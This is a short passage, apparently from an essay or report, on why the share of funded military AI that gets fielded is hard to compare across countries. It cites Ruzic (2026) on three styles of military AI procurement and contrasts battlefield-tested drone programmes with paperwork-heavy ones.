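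Calculating that share would require comparable data from each country, but military AI programmes differ a lot. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, distinguishes three approaches to buying military AI, which he calls "compliance-optimized, battlefield-validated, and systematically extractive". An army that tests its drones in battle every week may get far more working automation from the same number of contracts than one that takes years to complete paperwork. If American programmes turned out to field a quarter of the drones they had paid for, the rate could still be different in Russia or China.
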